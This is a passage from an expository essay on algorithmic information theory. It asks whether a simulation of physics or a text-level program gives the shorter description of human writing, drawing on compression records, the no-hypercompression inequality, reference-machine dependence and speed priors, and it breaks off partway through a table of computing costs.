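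The Polish information theorist Łukasz Dębowski connected this growth with facts and words in *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (2011). Informally, he proved that if a text of length n repeatedly describes n^β independent facts, it contains at least about n^β/log n different words. A fact here is the answer to a yes-or-no question, settled once by a fair coin flip, and a reader could work it out from any sufficiently long stretch of the text. A word is a string that the shortest grammar for the text defines as a unit.

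In the Santa Fe process, one of Dębowski's examples, each statement gives the number of a fact and its value, which is 0 or 1 and never changes. If fact number k comes up with probability proportional to 1/k², about 138 different facts appear in 10,000 statements and about 1,380 in a million. This corresponds to β = ½.

A program that uses only the text can handle this by keeping a table of values. It has to encode the number in every statement, but it encodes the value only the first time a fact appears. Over a million statements, the values take about 1,380 bits. A program with a fixed list of the first 138 facts would instead need an extra bit whenever the text mentioned any other fact, or about 4,400 bits in all. The gap between the two programs grows with the length of the text.

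For real writing, this implies that no fixed dictionary or list of facts will be complete, so the best text-level program has to keep learning. It also implies that if new facts were all such a program lacked, its excess would grow as n^β, more slowly than the corpus, and d would shrink as the text got longer. In the Santa Fe process, simulating physics would save none of the bits spent on new facts, because their values are coin flips.

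The theorem goes from facts to words, and its converse fails, so a growing vocabulary does not prove that a text describes facts. The vocabulary of real texts grows roughly as a power of their length, but so does the vocabulary of random typing, if whatever falls between two spaces counts as a word. The theorem also holds whatever the facts are about, and they could be spellings and rhymes as easily as the heights of mountains.

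### Upper bounds only

Each total for enwik9 is only an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity. The smallest total fell 17% between March and November 2026, from 107.3 to 89.4 million bytes, and nobody knows how much further it can fall.

A text can have a large compressed size even when a very short program outputs it. This would probably happen if a compressor that only looks for repeated patterns were given the digits of π. Shannon's lower bound doesn't rule out such a program, because it applies to a guesser who has only the preceding letters and knowledge of the language's statistics. People who guessed the decimal digits of π without calculating them would produce a "lower bound" close to 3.32 bits per digit, the same as for random digits.

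We also do not know how much of cmix-neif's 0.71 bits per byte a better program could remove. If chance accounts for 0.1 bits, the other 0.61 come from regularities that cmix-neif hasn't found, and a better program of any kind might remove them. If chance accounts for 0.7 bits, a simulation of physics could save almost nothing.

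## How much text is needed before the simulation is the shorter description?

When we know the lengths of two programs, we can calculate how much data it takes for one to become shorter than the other. For example, after about 500 binary digits, the 500-bit program for π becomes shorter than a program that treats the digits as coin flips. Hutter illustrates the same choice with only 29 digits, which are too few for the π program to be shorter.

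For human text, we have rough estimates of the world program's fixed length F, but not of the excess of the best text-level program. A theorem does limit how much any program could gain over a correct world program.

### How far any program can beat the true distribution

By the no-hypercompression inequality, if the text comes from the distribution P that the world program computes, the chance that another code beats −log₂ P(text) by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). The same limit is why real chance takes about as many bits to encode in every kind of program. The inequality holds because any text that the other code shortens by that much has probability at most 2^(−k) · 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its codeword. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of all such texts is at most 2^(−k).

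*A Short Course in Universal Coding* (Dębowski, 2024) calls this the Barron inequality. It was folklore among information theorists until Andrew Barron stated it formally in his doctoral thesis. An exercise in the textbook adds that the other code's average gain is at most 4 bits, if we count the gain as zero whenever that code does no better than P.

The limit also covers programs that nobody has thought of. If P is the right distribution, a very short program for the corpus is extremely unlikely to exist, although Chaitin's theorem prevents anyone from proving that there isn't one.

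The world program describes the text in F − log₂ P(text) bits. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−k), this is less than F + k bits longer than the shortest program. The higher estimate of F is 480,821 bits. With that estimate and k = 30, the world program is within about 60 kilobytes of the shortest program, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error. The bound is the same for a single novel as for all the writing in the world.

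The guarantee is weaker if someone chooses the text after seeing it. Consider a code for fair coin flips that assumes exactly half of them are heads. For a million flips, it saves about 10.3 bits when the assumption is true, which happens about one time in 1,250. But *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) points out that such coincidences almost surely recur infinitely often as the flips continue. Someone who could choose where to stop could therefore always make the special code look better than the true distribution.

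The same problem affects the world program, because its location index and bridge rule are chosen to fit the corpus. If these parts take L bits, adding up the chances of failure over all the possible choices weakens the guarantee by only L bits. Since L is part of F, the world program is still less than 2F + k bits longer than the shortest program.

All this assumes that the world program computes the right probabilities. If errors in its laws added 0.001 bits per character, the description of a corpus of 10^12 characters would grow by a billion bits, which is about 2,000 times the higher estimate of F. But the laws only have to be right about whatever affects writing, so a mistake about the centres of black holes probably wouldn't matter.

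A correct world program is therefore close to the shortest description, but any text-level program with an excess smaller than F would be shorter.

### One bit in 6.7 million characters

We take F, the fixed part of a world program's length, to be 200,000 bits, a round figure between the lower and higher estimates. No published source gives a break-even point for the corpus, but we can make a rough calculation from F and the compressed size of enwik9. The 2024 Hutter Prize winner compresses enwik9 to 886 million bits, including the decompressor. A world program would offset F if its residual bits came to 0.023% less than that total. Compared with the smaller November 2026 total of about 715 million bits, it would have to save 0.028%.

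Text-level programs have recently saved far more than this. Between March and November 2026, the smallest total for enwik9 fell by about 143 million bits, roughly 700 times the fixed number of bits assumed for the world program. The earlier record program did not exploit many of the text's regularities, and people found them without simulating physics.

For a larger corpus, the break-even length follows from the inequality F < c + dn, where c is the length of the text-level program and d its loss per character:

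n = (F − c)/d.

Let c be 50,000 bits, somewhat more than the zipped decompressor of zpaq. The text-level program then starts with an advantage of 150,000 bits. If a novel has 500,000 characters, the world program becomes the shorter one at these lengths:

| Loss of the text-level program (bits per character) | Break-even length (characters) | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 million | 3 novels |
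| 0.001 | 150 million | 300 novels |
| 0.00001 | 15 billion | 30,000 novels |
| 0.0000001 | 1.5 trillion | 3 million novels |

For a corpus of 10^12 characters, the world program is shorter if the text-level program uses more than one extra bit per 6.7 million characters (about 13 novels). Any existing compressor very probably uses far more than that.

But the world program has to be shorter than the best possible text-level program, not just the best existing one. The best possible one leaves out only regularities that take more bits to describe than they save. If a minor regularity takes 50 bits to describe and saves 40, including it would make the program ten bits longer, so the best text-level program leaves it out, along with the 40-bit saving.

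A world program can produce many such regularities without extra code, because they all follow from the same laws. If each one saves 40 bits, the world program needs 3,750 of them to offset the text-level program's advantage of 150,000 bits. With 2,000 regularities the text-level program would still be shorter, but with a million the world program would be shorter by almost 40 million bits.

A corpus of 10^12 characters probably contains more than 3,750 small regularities that follow from physics and biology. These might include which typing mistakes people make with cold hands, or how descriptions of a colour change with the light. A text-level program can describe many of them together. A rough model of hands and keyboards might account for hundreds of kinds of typing mistakes, and a learning program can find patterns that its author never wrote down. It is unknown how many regularities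 remain after the text-level program uses every broader rule worth including.

### Losses that level off

The break-even formula treats the loss per character as constant. That is reasonable for a program with a permanent limitation, such as one that ignores everything more than 100 characters back. For other programs, the total loss can grow more slowly, or even stop growing. If it stops growing, a simulation may never be the shorter description.

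Suppose a laboratory notebook lists the pressure of a gas in a sealed flask at different temperatures. The rule that pressure is proportional to absolute temperature predicts each reading about as precisely as the gauge can measure it. A program that simulates every molecule in the flask predicts the same digits, but it is longer because it also has to specify how molecules behave. It would still be longer if the notebook had a thousand more pages of readings.

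Human writing would be like the gas if a text-level program shorter than the world program gave nearly the right probabilities for everything people write. Nobody has found such a program. People are much more varied than gases, which makes a short substitute for physics less plausible, but no theorem rules one out.

A code's redundancy is the extra length it uses compared with a code based on the true distribution. For stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any sufficiently long sample, a good learning method can eventually bring its redundancy per character close to zero. But *The Redundancy of a Computable Code* (2009) notes that no universal rate of redundancy exists for these processes, so no single limit on how fast the method learns applies to all of them. Human writing isn't even stationary, because languages change over time.

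The same paper notes, as a "surprising contrast", that the redundancy can be very small when a program can compute the parameters of the source. If a coin lands heads with a probability of exactly 1/3, a program that estimates this probability from the results needs about ½ log₂ n extra bits after n flips, which is 20 bits after 10^12 flips and 25 after 10^15. A program that states the probability as 1/3 might need ten extra bits, however many flips follow. The redundancy can therefore stop growing once the program contains the exact rule.

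Facts are an intermediate case. Their number might grow as a power of the text's length, as in Dębowski's model, but only those predictable from physics give the world program an advantage. Suppose that a text of n characters contains 0.1 · √n one-bit facts that a world program can derive and a text-level program has to learn. After a million characters, the text-level program has lost 100 bits. If this loss grew in proportion to the text's length, it would reach 150,000 bits after 1.5 billion characters. Because it grows with the square root of the length instead, reaching 150,000 bits takes 2.25 trillion characters, 1,500 times as much text.

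The two kinds of growth are very hard to tell apart in a short text, because both programs in this example have lost 100 bits after a million characters. Compression results for a billion bytes of Wikipedia may therefore be a poor guide to results for a corpus a thousand times as long.

The answer also depends on where the excess levels off. If a text-level program's total excess, including its own length, never rises above 100,000 bits, a world program with a fixed overhead of 200,000 bits will never be shorter. If the excess levels off at ten million bits, the world program will be shorter once the text is long enough to bring the excess above 200,000.

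### Spectral lines and eclipses

Hybrid programs, which combine rules about text with pieces of physics, are probably the strongest alternatives to the world program, because they can include whichever pieces save more bits than they take to encode.

Tables of spectral lines are a good example. When an atom drops from a higher energy level to a lower one, it emits light whose wavelength depends on the difference between the two energies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a database of these lines. NIST's *Atomic Spectroscopy Databases* gives an older count of more than 180,000 lines and 90,000 energy levels. *Current Status of Atomic Spectroscopy Databases at NIST* gives about 250,000 lines and 109,000 levels for version 5.3.

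NIST's *Atomic Spectra Database Contents* explains that, for lines with known energy levels, the database lists both the observed wavelength and the Ritz wavelength, which NIST derives from those levels. A text-level program can therefore produce the whole Ritz column with little extra code by subtracting one level's energy from the other's and converting the result into a wavelength.

The observed wavelengths differ slightly from the calculated ones because of measurement errors. NIST states that, for about 90% of its data, the uncertainty is between 2.5 and 25 units of the last decimal place. If the errors follow a bell curve, correcting a calculated wavelength takes about 3 to 7 bits, whereas writing out a seven-digit number takes 23. If all 250,000 lines have known levels and seven-digit observed wavelengths, the subtraction rule saves 4 to 5 million bits on the observed wavelengths alone,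 many times the length of the rule.

This rule barely counts as physics, because the physicist Walther Ritz proposed it in 1908 after studying the numbers, before quantum mechanics explained why it worked. A compressor that searched for arithmetic relations between columns might find it too.

A program that contains quantum theory can compute the energy levels themselves. At seven digits each, with the same allowance for errors, this saves about 2 million bits on 109,000 levels. The program can also calculate the probability of each transition, which subtraction can't do. NIST's older count includes these probabilities for 73,000 lines. For atoms with many electrons, these calculations are far too large for existing computers to carry out to seven digits, but computing time doesn't count toward description length.

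Even the entire Standard Model and gravity would take 160,000 bits by Hutter's higher guess, and including them would save the program more than ten times that many bits on the energy levels in this one database. The program would also need code to describe each atom, but not much, because an atom is mostly determined by its nuclear charge and number of electrons. The shortest program for a corpus that includes the database could therefore very plausibly contain laws of physics.

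But it would use them to calculate the properties of isolated atoms. It could do this without a location index and without simulating the big bang or the physicist who measures the lines and types the results. Simulating the physicist would help only with predicting the errors. Correcting these takes about 0.8 to 1.7 million bits in total, and a simulation of the laboratories might predict some of them. Much of the rest would be noise, and a text-level program could also learn that a certain laboratory's wavelengths are always slightly too long.

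A table of solar eclipses is a smaller example. About 12,000 solar eclipses happen in 5,000 years, all at new moon. Each comes one, five or six lunar months after the last, so specifying the gap takes at most 1.6 bits. The time of a new moon can differ by up to about 14 hours from the time given by the average cycle, so recording it to the nearest second takes nearly 17 more bits. With no other astronomy, listing the eclipse times takes about 220,000 bits.

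A planetary routine can replace almost all of these bits. The masses, positions and velocities of the Sun, the Moon and the eight planets are 70 numbers, or 2,800 bits at 40 bits each. The code for their motion might take several thousand more. The routine would save about 200,000 bits on the times, and more if the table also gives the path of each eclipse across the Earth.

Modern eclipse tables come from computer programs, so the shortest description of a table may be a version of the program that produced it. That version would reproduce the original's approximations and rounding errors, which a perfect simulation of the real Moon would not. The physics that best predicts a text can therefore be the physics its author used, even where that physics is wrong.

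Hutter notes that a simple table of a theory's errors is often not enough, and that some errors need a correction program instead. A hybrid program could be mostly approximate theories and their corrections, with one routine for atoms, another for orbits, and many others for grammar, arithmetic and writers' habits.

A hybrid that already contains the laws of physics needs only a starting state, a location index and a bridge rule to become a world program. If a short rule gives the starting state, these additions total between about 32,000 and 321,000 bits on the earlier estimates for the location index and bridge rule. The world program can also drop the hybrid's separate rules about language and people if the simulation produces the same regularities.

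However, the tables of atoms and eclipses no longer favour the world program, because the hybrid predicts them just as well. The world program has to make up for its remaining extra length by better predicting what people do, such as how they choose words, make mistakes and respond to events. The laws of physics help least with these parts of the text unless the simulation is complete, and a good model of human behaviour might be an adequate substitute.

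### How much physics three video frames reveal

One short story suggests that an ideal reasoner would need very little data to discover physics. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that reaches Earth at one bit per second. After about seven weeks, people have received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a picture 512 cells wide and 256 high, and one of their leading theories is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second picture is consistent with those objects having moved slightly, and physicists begin to work out the laws of their motion.

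The story's moral is that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. It claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still prefer Newton's theory.

A physical law shortens the description only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. General relativity may save none in describing the apple, even though an uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 7.4 million bits, 46 times Hutter's higher guess for the length of all the laws.

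In a detailed reply, the computational physicist titotal argues that the first few frames of a video of a falling apple could reveal that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. Later frames add less because they mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. A video of two falling apples even seems to count against Newtonian gravity, since they fall side by side and don't visibly attract each other.

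The gravitational attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons, which would move each apple about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre, which is about ten times too small, but the conclusion is the same.) By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much.

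Theories simpler than attraction between masses explain the video just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. titotal points out that a program that explains the fall by attraction between masses has to add an object outside the picture, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. The program needs extra bits to describe this object and the law of attraction, and they don't reduce the number of bits needed to encode the video.

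Suppose general relativity takes 2,000 more bits to specify than a rule that unsupported objects accelerate downward. The universal predictor would still include general relativity after three frames, so the story is right that an ideal reasoner could consider it, but the theory would have only 2^(−2000) of the simpler rule's weight.

titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the reply's two sample images were computer graphics, and that neither program used Newtonian gravity or general relativity. The shortest description of such an image would probably be a drawing routine. Fiction creates a similar problem for the simulation of human text, because a novel can describe a world with different laws. A world program handles this by simulating the novelist, which costs far more than a few rules about what happens in novels.

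A contest inspired by the story tested how easily people could recover a short program from its output. According to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser published a binary file and allowed two weeks for the search, but readers found the program in two days. The program kept a queue of numbers, repeatedly took two of them, x and y, and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end. If a number became too large, the program halved it and put it back instead.

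The organiser considered the puzzle too easy. The file stored numbers in a standard format and contained every number that passed through the queue. A later post, *Challenge*, presented a harder file, generated by a program of similar length that takes nearly ten minutes to run. Human text differs from the first file in a more important way, because it records only a tiny part of the world that produced it. The contest supports the idea that a short program can leave obvious traces in its complete history, but it provides little evidence about whether a few readings from a much larger system would show such traces.

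However, the corpus contains better evidence about physics than a webcam video does. titotal argues that discovering laws requires experiments that isolate one effect from the others, such as Henry Cavendish's measurement of gravity between heavy metal balls. A video of an apple contains no such experiment, but the corpus includes reports of thousands of them, as well as centuries of astronomical observations, so a lack of suitable data is not an objection to finding physics in human text.

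Even with good data, the shortest program can use a patched theory instead of a better one. Newton's theory gets the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit wrong by about 40 arcseconds per century. General relativity removes the error, but a program could also keep Newton's theory and add a small drift to Mercury's orbit. General relativity is assumed to need 2,000 bits. If the drift took only 30, data on Mercury alone would never make general relativity the shorter option, no matter how many positions the corpus listed.

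Zahavy (2026) makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump* that data compression cannot explain how Einstein discovered general relativity, because there were too few observations at the time. This is convincing for the text available in 1915. But today's corpus also contains measurements of starlight bending near the Sun, satellite clocks running at a different rate from those on the ground, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. A program based on Newton's theory would need a separate correction for each, and together these could easily take more than 2,000 bits.

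## Does the answer depend on the programming language?

The answer depends on the programming language if translating between languages takes more bits than the difference in length between the world program and its shortest rival. The estimates so far assume an ordinary language such as C, which Hutter used when he guessed the length of the laws of physics.

The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. Suppose that machine U behaves exactly like machine V after reading a certain string of bits, called an emulator. Any program for V then works on U if the emulator precedes it. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), writes this as

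K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x),

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest emulator. An emulator can easily be longer than the 150,000 bits by which the text-level program starts ahead of the world program.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order of choices matters. The difference in complexity per character between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the string grows, but if the string is fixed first, the choice of machines can make the difference "literally anything". The corpus is a fixed string, so the theorem does not prevent someone from designing a machine that favours one side.

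### A physics machine and an English machine

Müller shows how to build such a machine for a string of a million coin flips. The machine prints this string if a program's first bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. It is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with a 1 added to the front. But the string's probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine to more than 1/2. If the stored string were the corpus, the shortest program for human text would be the single bit 0.

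Two less blatant machines are built the same way. When a program starts with 0, the physics machine runs the laws of physics and reads the rest of the program as the starting state, location index and bridge rule. The English machine responds to the same 0 by running the 50,000-bit text-level program, a language model that learns as it decodes, and reads the rest as encoded text.

Suppose the bridge rule is twice as long as the laws, so that the laws account for about 66,000 of the world program's 200,000 bits. Suppose also that the text-level program loses one bit per ten million characters. The table gives each program's excess in bits for two corpus lengths.

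| Reference machine | World program | Text-level program, 1 trillion characters | Text-level program, 1.7 trillion characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200,000 | 150,000 | 220,000 |
| Physics | 134,001 | 150,001 | 220,001 |
| English | 200,001 | 100,001 | 170,001 |

On the ordinary machine, the text-level program is shorter for the smaller corpus, and the world program is shorter for the larger one. The world program is shorter for both corpora on the physics machine, and the text-level program is shorter for both on the English machine.

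The physics machine gives the world program no advantage over a hybrid that already contains the laws, for instance because it uses them to compute spectral lines. Both programs become 66,000 bits shorter, so the difference in length stays the same. A machine would need a built-in bridge rule to change that, and a bridge rule is a much odder thing to build into a computer than a set of equations.

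An English machine that stored a fully trained network could have a far larger effect. In the earlier invented example, learning took 5.4 × 10^10 bits over a corpus of 10^12 characters, and such a machine would save all of those bits. Many of them describe accidents such as spellings and names, so the text-level program could take fewer bits than the true physical distribution. The no-hypercompression inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to codes that weren't fitted to the text, and this network was trained on the corpus. A world program could recover some of the difference by keeping only the simulated histories in which people speak the stored language.

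### A person in a room as the reference machine

One participant in an online discussion proposed using a human brain as the reference machine. A person sits in an empty room with an endless notebook, reads a program written in English and writes down the output. The machine is universal if the person lives long enough and follows instructions reliably. On this machine, "A witch did it" is a very short hypothesis, because the reader already knows what a witch is.

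Other participants replied that the hypothesis must still specify what the witch did and why it led to these observations and no others. That takes many bits if the observations are detailed, so the witch hypothesis is less of a problem than it seems. The two machines do differ, however. The sentence "Run the following Python program:" has 33 characters, so at eight bits each, the shortest description for the human reader is at most 264 bits longer than the shortest Python program. Translating in the other direction requires a Python program that behaves like the reader. Encoding the reader's knowledge of English alone would take about 12.5 million bits by Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess, more than 60 times the fixed number of bits assumed for the world program.

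For human text, this reader resembles the identical twin in Shannon's guessing game. A text-level program could be a one-sentence instruction to keep guessing the next letter, followed by the corrections. But the world program would become shorter too. A reader who has studied physics knows the Standard Model. The reader also knows what a star, a person and a computer file are, and Hutter's 111-bit index leaves out these definitions. A page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, might be enough to request a simulation of the universe and a copy of a particular file, although the reader still couldn't supply a consistent theory of matter and gravity, since nobody has one. It is therefore not obvious which program a human reader would shorten more.

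A common objection to this proposal is that a brain contains what somebody has already learned, whereas the reference machine should represent the starting point of learning. The objection is fair but hard to turn into a rule, because Python's designers also drew on what people had learned when they chose operations that people had found useful.

### The search for a natural machine

Choosing the machine with the shortest description is circular, because that description has to be written in some language, and one can design a machine on which its own description is the shortest. Müller tried to avoid this problem by comparing how easily machines emulate each other. His coin-flip machine needs one bit to emulate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it. The physics and English machines are also less natural than the ordinary one by this test.

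To turn this into a measure, Müller considered a random walk in which a universal machine reads random bits. After each bit, the machine behaves like a possibly different machine, and the walk avoids any bit that would make it stop being universal. Machines that are easy to emulate should come up often. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share could serve as the machine's weight, and averaging over all machines would give every string a probability that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

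Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines in which the first emulates the second with probability 1/2, the second emulates the third with probability 3/4, the third emulates the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least a 28% chance of moving along the series forever and never returning.

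Müller also found a deeper obstacle, which he calls renaming. For every machine there is another that runs the same programs but swaps their outputs according to a fixed computable rule. The two machines have the same pattern of emulation, so a measure based on emulation has to treat them alike. One such rule swaps the corpus with an equally long string of zeros and leaves every other string unchanged, so the corpus is as simple on the new machine as the zeros were on the original. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Excluding this rule as too complicated, because it contains the whole corpus, would again require choosing a language in which to measure its complexity.

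His method does work for some restricted sets of machines. But exchanging the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another set that works equally well, so somebody still has to choose the set.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a simpler test: accepting only machines that have short emulators to and from an agreed reference machine. As they note, this just moves the choice to the reference machine. Their results also suggest that short emulators are not always enough. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses a universal predictor to choose its actions. On one of their machines, AIXI gives great weight to the hypothesis that its rewards will stop forever if it departs from a certain policy. As long as it expects more than, say, a thousandth of the maximum reward from that policy, it keeps to it and never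 learns that the hypothesis is false. That machine can emulate the ordinary one with only ten extra bits.

Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine, because a predictor receives the next character whether or not its forecast was right. Leike and Hutter note that, for deterministic sequences, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Even a large constant can leave the answer to our question unchanged. If a machine required a million meaningless bits before every program, all the world programs and text-level programs would become longer by the same amount. The answer changes only if the machine shortens one kind of program more than the other.

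### Is a shorter program more likely to be right?

The argument for the world program assumes that shorter programs deserve more weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler hypotheses, and people often say that Solomonoff's method justifies the rule.

Sterkenburg doubts this. Short programs get more weight because fair coin flips generate the programs, but the coin need not be fair. If it landed on 1 nine times out of ten, a long program made mostly of 1s could get more weight than a short one made of 0s. Sterkenburg proves that such a coin, used with suitable universal machines, produces exactly the same class of predictors as a fair one. Mixtures of hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights also produce that class. All the predictors in it learn every computable pattern in the long run because each gives some weight to every hypothesis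 in a very broad class. A preference for short programs adds nothing to this guarantee.

Even if the world program is the shortest on some machine, we can conclude that the corpus probably came from such a program only if we have a separate reason to trust that machine's measure of length. Physicists have such a reason for preferring short laws if they think compact equations have predicted new observations well in the past. Location indices and bridge rules have no comparable record.

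Sterkenburg makes a similar point about the claim that practical learning methods approximate Solomonoff's ideal. Any computable method counts as an approximation if one chooses a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the calculation. Describing a language model as such an approximation therefore gives no information about whether it simulates physics.

### How much text outweighs the choice of machine?

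*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the standard defence, that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. Suppose an interpreter for either of two ordinary languages takes 10,000 bits to write in the other. Changing languages can then lengthen or shorten the best program of each kind by at most 10,000 bits, so the gap between them changes by at most 20,000 bits. A text-level program that loses 0.001 bits per character loses 20,000 bits in 20 million characters, or about 40 novels. Over a trillion characters it loses a billion bits, which would outweigh even the 12.5 million bits of the human reader's English.

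The treatise adds that the choice of language matters less if prior knowledge, ideally all of science, precedes the string. The corpus already contains most of what people have written about science, so any additional knowledge would have to come from elsewhere. The result would then also depend on what was chosen as the prefix. A long prefix of telescope images would help programs that contain physics, but a prefix of private letters might not.

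*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) examines the limits of the defence. After ten zeros in a row, a predictor based on Python should predict another zero, because a program that prints only zeros is shorter than one that switches to ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program that switches is shorter. The usual reply is a theorem that predictors based on different machines almost surely converge as the data grow, but the theorem applies to ideal predictors, which nobody can compute.

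Computable approximations of Solomonoff's ideal predictor need not converge with one another. Neth supports this with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which the predictor gives each next bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor never does better on it than guessing. Every computable predictor therefore misses some computable pattern, and two predictors that miss different patterns may disagree forever. Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff's method cannot both dismiss the choice of machine by appealing to convergence and dismiss the lack of computability by appealing to approximation. The argument about human text concerns the ideal predictor, so it can keep the convergence theorem, but it then implies little about any predictor that somebody could build.

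The defence also works only if the text-level program's excess keeps growing, and fast enough. In the earlier example, where the loss grows as 0.1 · √n bits, the break-even length was 2.25 trillion characters. If a change of language moves the text-level program's starting advantage by 20,000 bits in either direction, the break-even length can be anywhere from 1.69 to 2.89 trillion characters. The answer for a corpus of two trillion characters could then differ between two ordinary languages, though for three trillion it would be the same in both.

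If the excess levels off, different languages may never agree on which program is shorter, however long the text is. A total excess of ten million bits is so far above 200,000 that no ordinary language would change the result. But suppose that the text-level program's excess, including its own length, levels off at 195,000 bits on one machine. The text-level program is then 5,000 bits shorter than the world program and has 2^5,000 times its weight. On another ordinary machine, the gap could shift by 20,000 bits, making the world program 15,000 bits shorter and giving it 2^15,000 times the text-level program's weight. More text would not settle the disagreement, because once the excess stops growing, both programs give almost the same probabilities to whatever comes next. The ideal predictors on the two machines would make almost identical predictions about the next character while giving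 nearly all their weight to different explanations for it. AIXI keeps its false belief about lost rewards for the same reason, since nothing it observes while following the policy counts against that belief.

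## What changes when computing time is limited?

In the argument for the world program, programs can run for any length of time. If slow programs instead get less weight than fast ones, an approximate simulation of physics can still compete with text-level programs. If every program must finish within a number of steps that real computers can carry out, even a rough simulation of the Earth's history is far too slow.

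### Levin's Kt and the speed prior

A standard way to count running time is Kt complexity, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced. Kt(x) is the smallest value of

length of p + log₂ (number of steps p takes to output x)

over all programs p that output x. Doubling the running time adds one bit. If the 500-bit program for π takes 10^12 steps to print a million binary digits, its Kt length is 540 bits, still far below a million.

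Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior uses the same idea for prediction, and his forecast about neutron decay relied on this prior. The definition starts from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of L ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps, so every extra bit halves a program's share of the time. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show that a program of L bits that takes t steps contributes about 2^(−2L)/t to the probability of its output. They propose a variant in which the program contributes 2^(−L)/t, so its weight depends directly on its Kt length.

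The doubled length in Schmidhuber's version could distort probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten. Roughly speaking, doubling the length of every codeword has the same effect as squaring the probabilities, so the ratio of heads to tails would become 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the predictor would expect heads 98.8% of the time. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's version predicts well if a fast program generates the sequence deterministically, but they leave the question open for random sources.

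Their own variant also works for random sources if a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the text's length. Its extra loss over n symbols, compared with a predictor that knows the source, grows at most like √(n log n). For a trillion symbols, that is several million times a constant. If the source is deterministic, the number of wrong guesses grows only as the logarithm of n.

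It is unclear whether this guarantee covers human text. The true probability of a text is a sum over all the physical histories that produce it, and the time needed to compute such a sum may grow exponentially. For a single finite corpus, "polynomial time" has no definite meaning, because even a start-up time of 10^120 steps counts as a constant.

Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues show that neither can be computed in polynomial time. Their methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own.

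### How long would it take to simulate the universe?

Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits since the big bang. The limit on operations comes from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. For all the matter within our horizon, the total is roughly the square of the universe's age in units of Planck time. The limit on bits is the most information that this matter could store. Including gravity would raise it to about 10^120 bits, though Lloyd warns that this depends on a quantum theory of gravity that doesn't exist yet.

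The same numbers are lower bounds for simulating the universe on a quantum computer. Under Kt, 10^120 operations add log₂ 10^120, or 399 bits, to the length of the world program. Lloyd leaves open how many extra operations the Standard Model would require, but even 10^30 times as many would add only another 100 bits. The total of about 500 bits is small compared with the 200,000 bits assumed for the world program's fixed length.

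Simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer can take far longer. The state of N quantum bits consists of up to 2^N numbers, one for each combination of zeros and ones. A program that stores and updates all of them takes at least 2^N steps, which adds at least N bits to its Kt length. For the whole universe, N is 10^90. No corpus could be long enough to give this simulation the lowest Kt length, because a program can print any text by containing it, and the universe's matter couldn't store a text of more than 10^90 bits.

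The choice of reference machine therefore matters more under Kt than it does for length alone. Switching between an ordinary computer and a quantum computer changes program lengths by at most a constant, but it could change the Kt length of an exact world program from a few hundred thousand bits on the quantum computer to 10^90 on the ordinary one. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers need exponential time to simulate quantum systems in general, but most researchers expect that they do.

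### Cheaper simulations

An approximate simulation could treat small groups of particles exactly and use simpler physics for the forces between groups. Adding one two-state particle to every group doubles the running time, which adds one bit to the Kt length. Groups of 10,000 such particles would add about 10,000 bits, a twentieth of the world program's assumed fixed length, even though no real computer could finish the calculation.

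A program could also skip most of the universe and simulate only the Earth, which contains about 10^50 atoms. Simulating them for 4.5 billion years in steps of a femtosecond (10^(−15) seconds), at 1,000 operations per atom per step, would take about 1.4 × 10^85 operations. Training Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, took about 10^25 operations, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

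| Calculation | Operations | Bits added under Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large language model | 10^25 | 83 |
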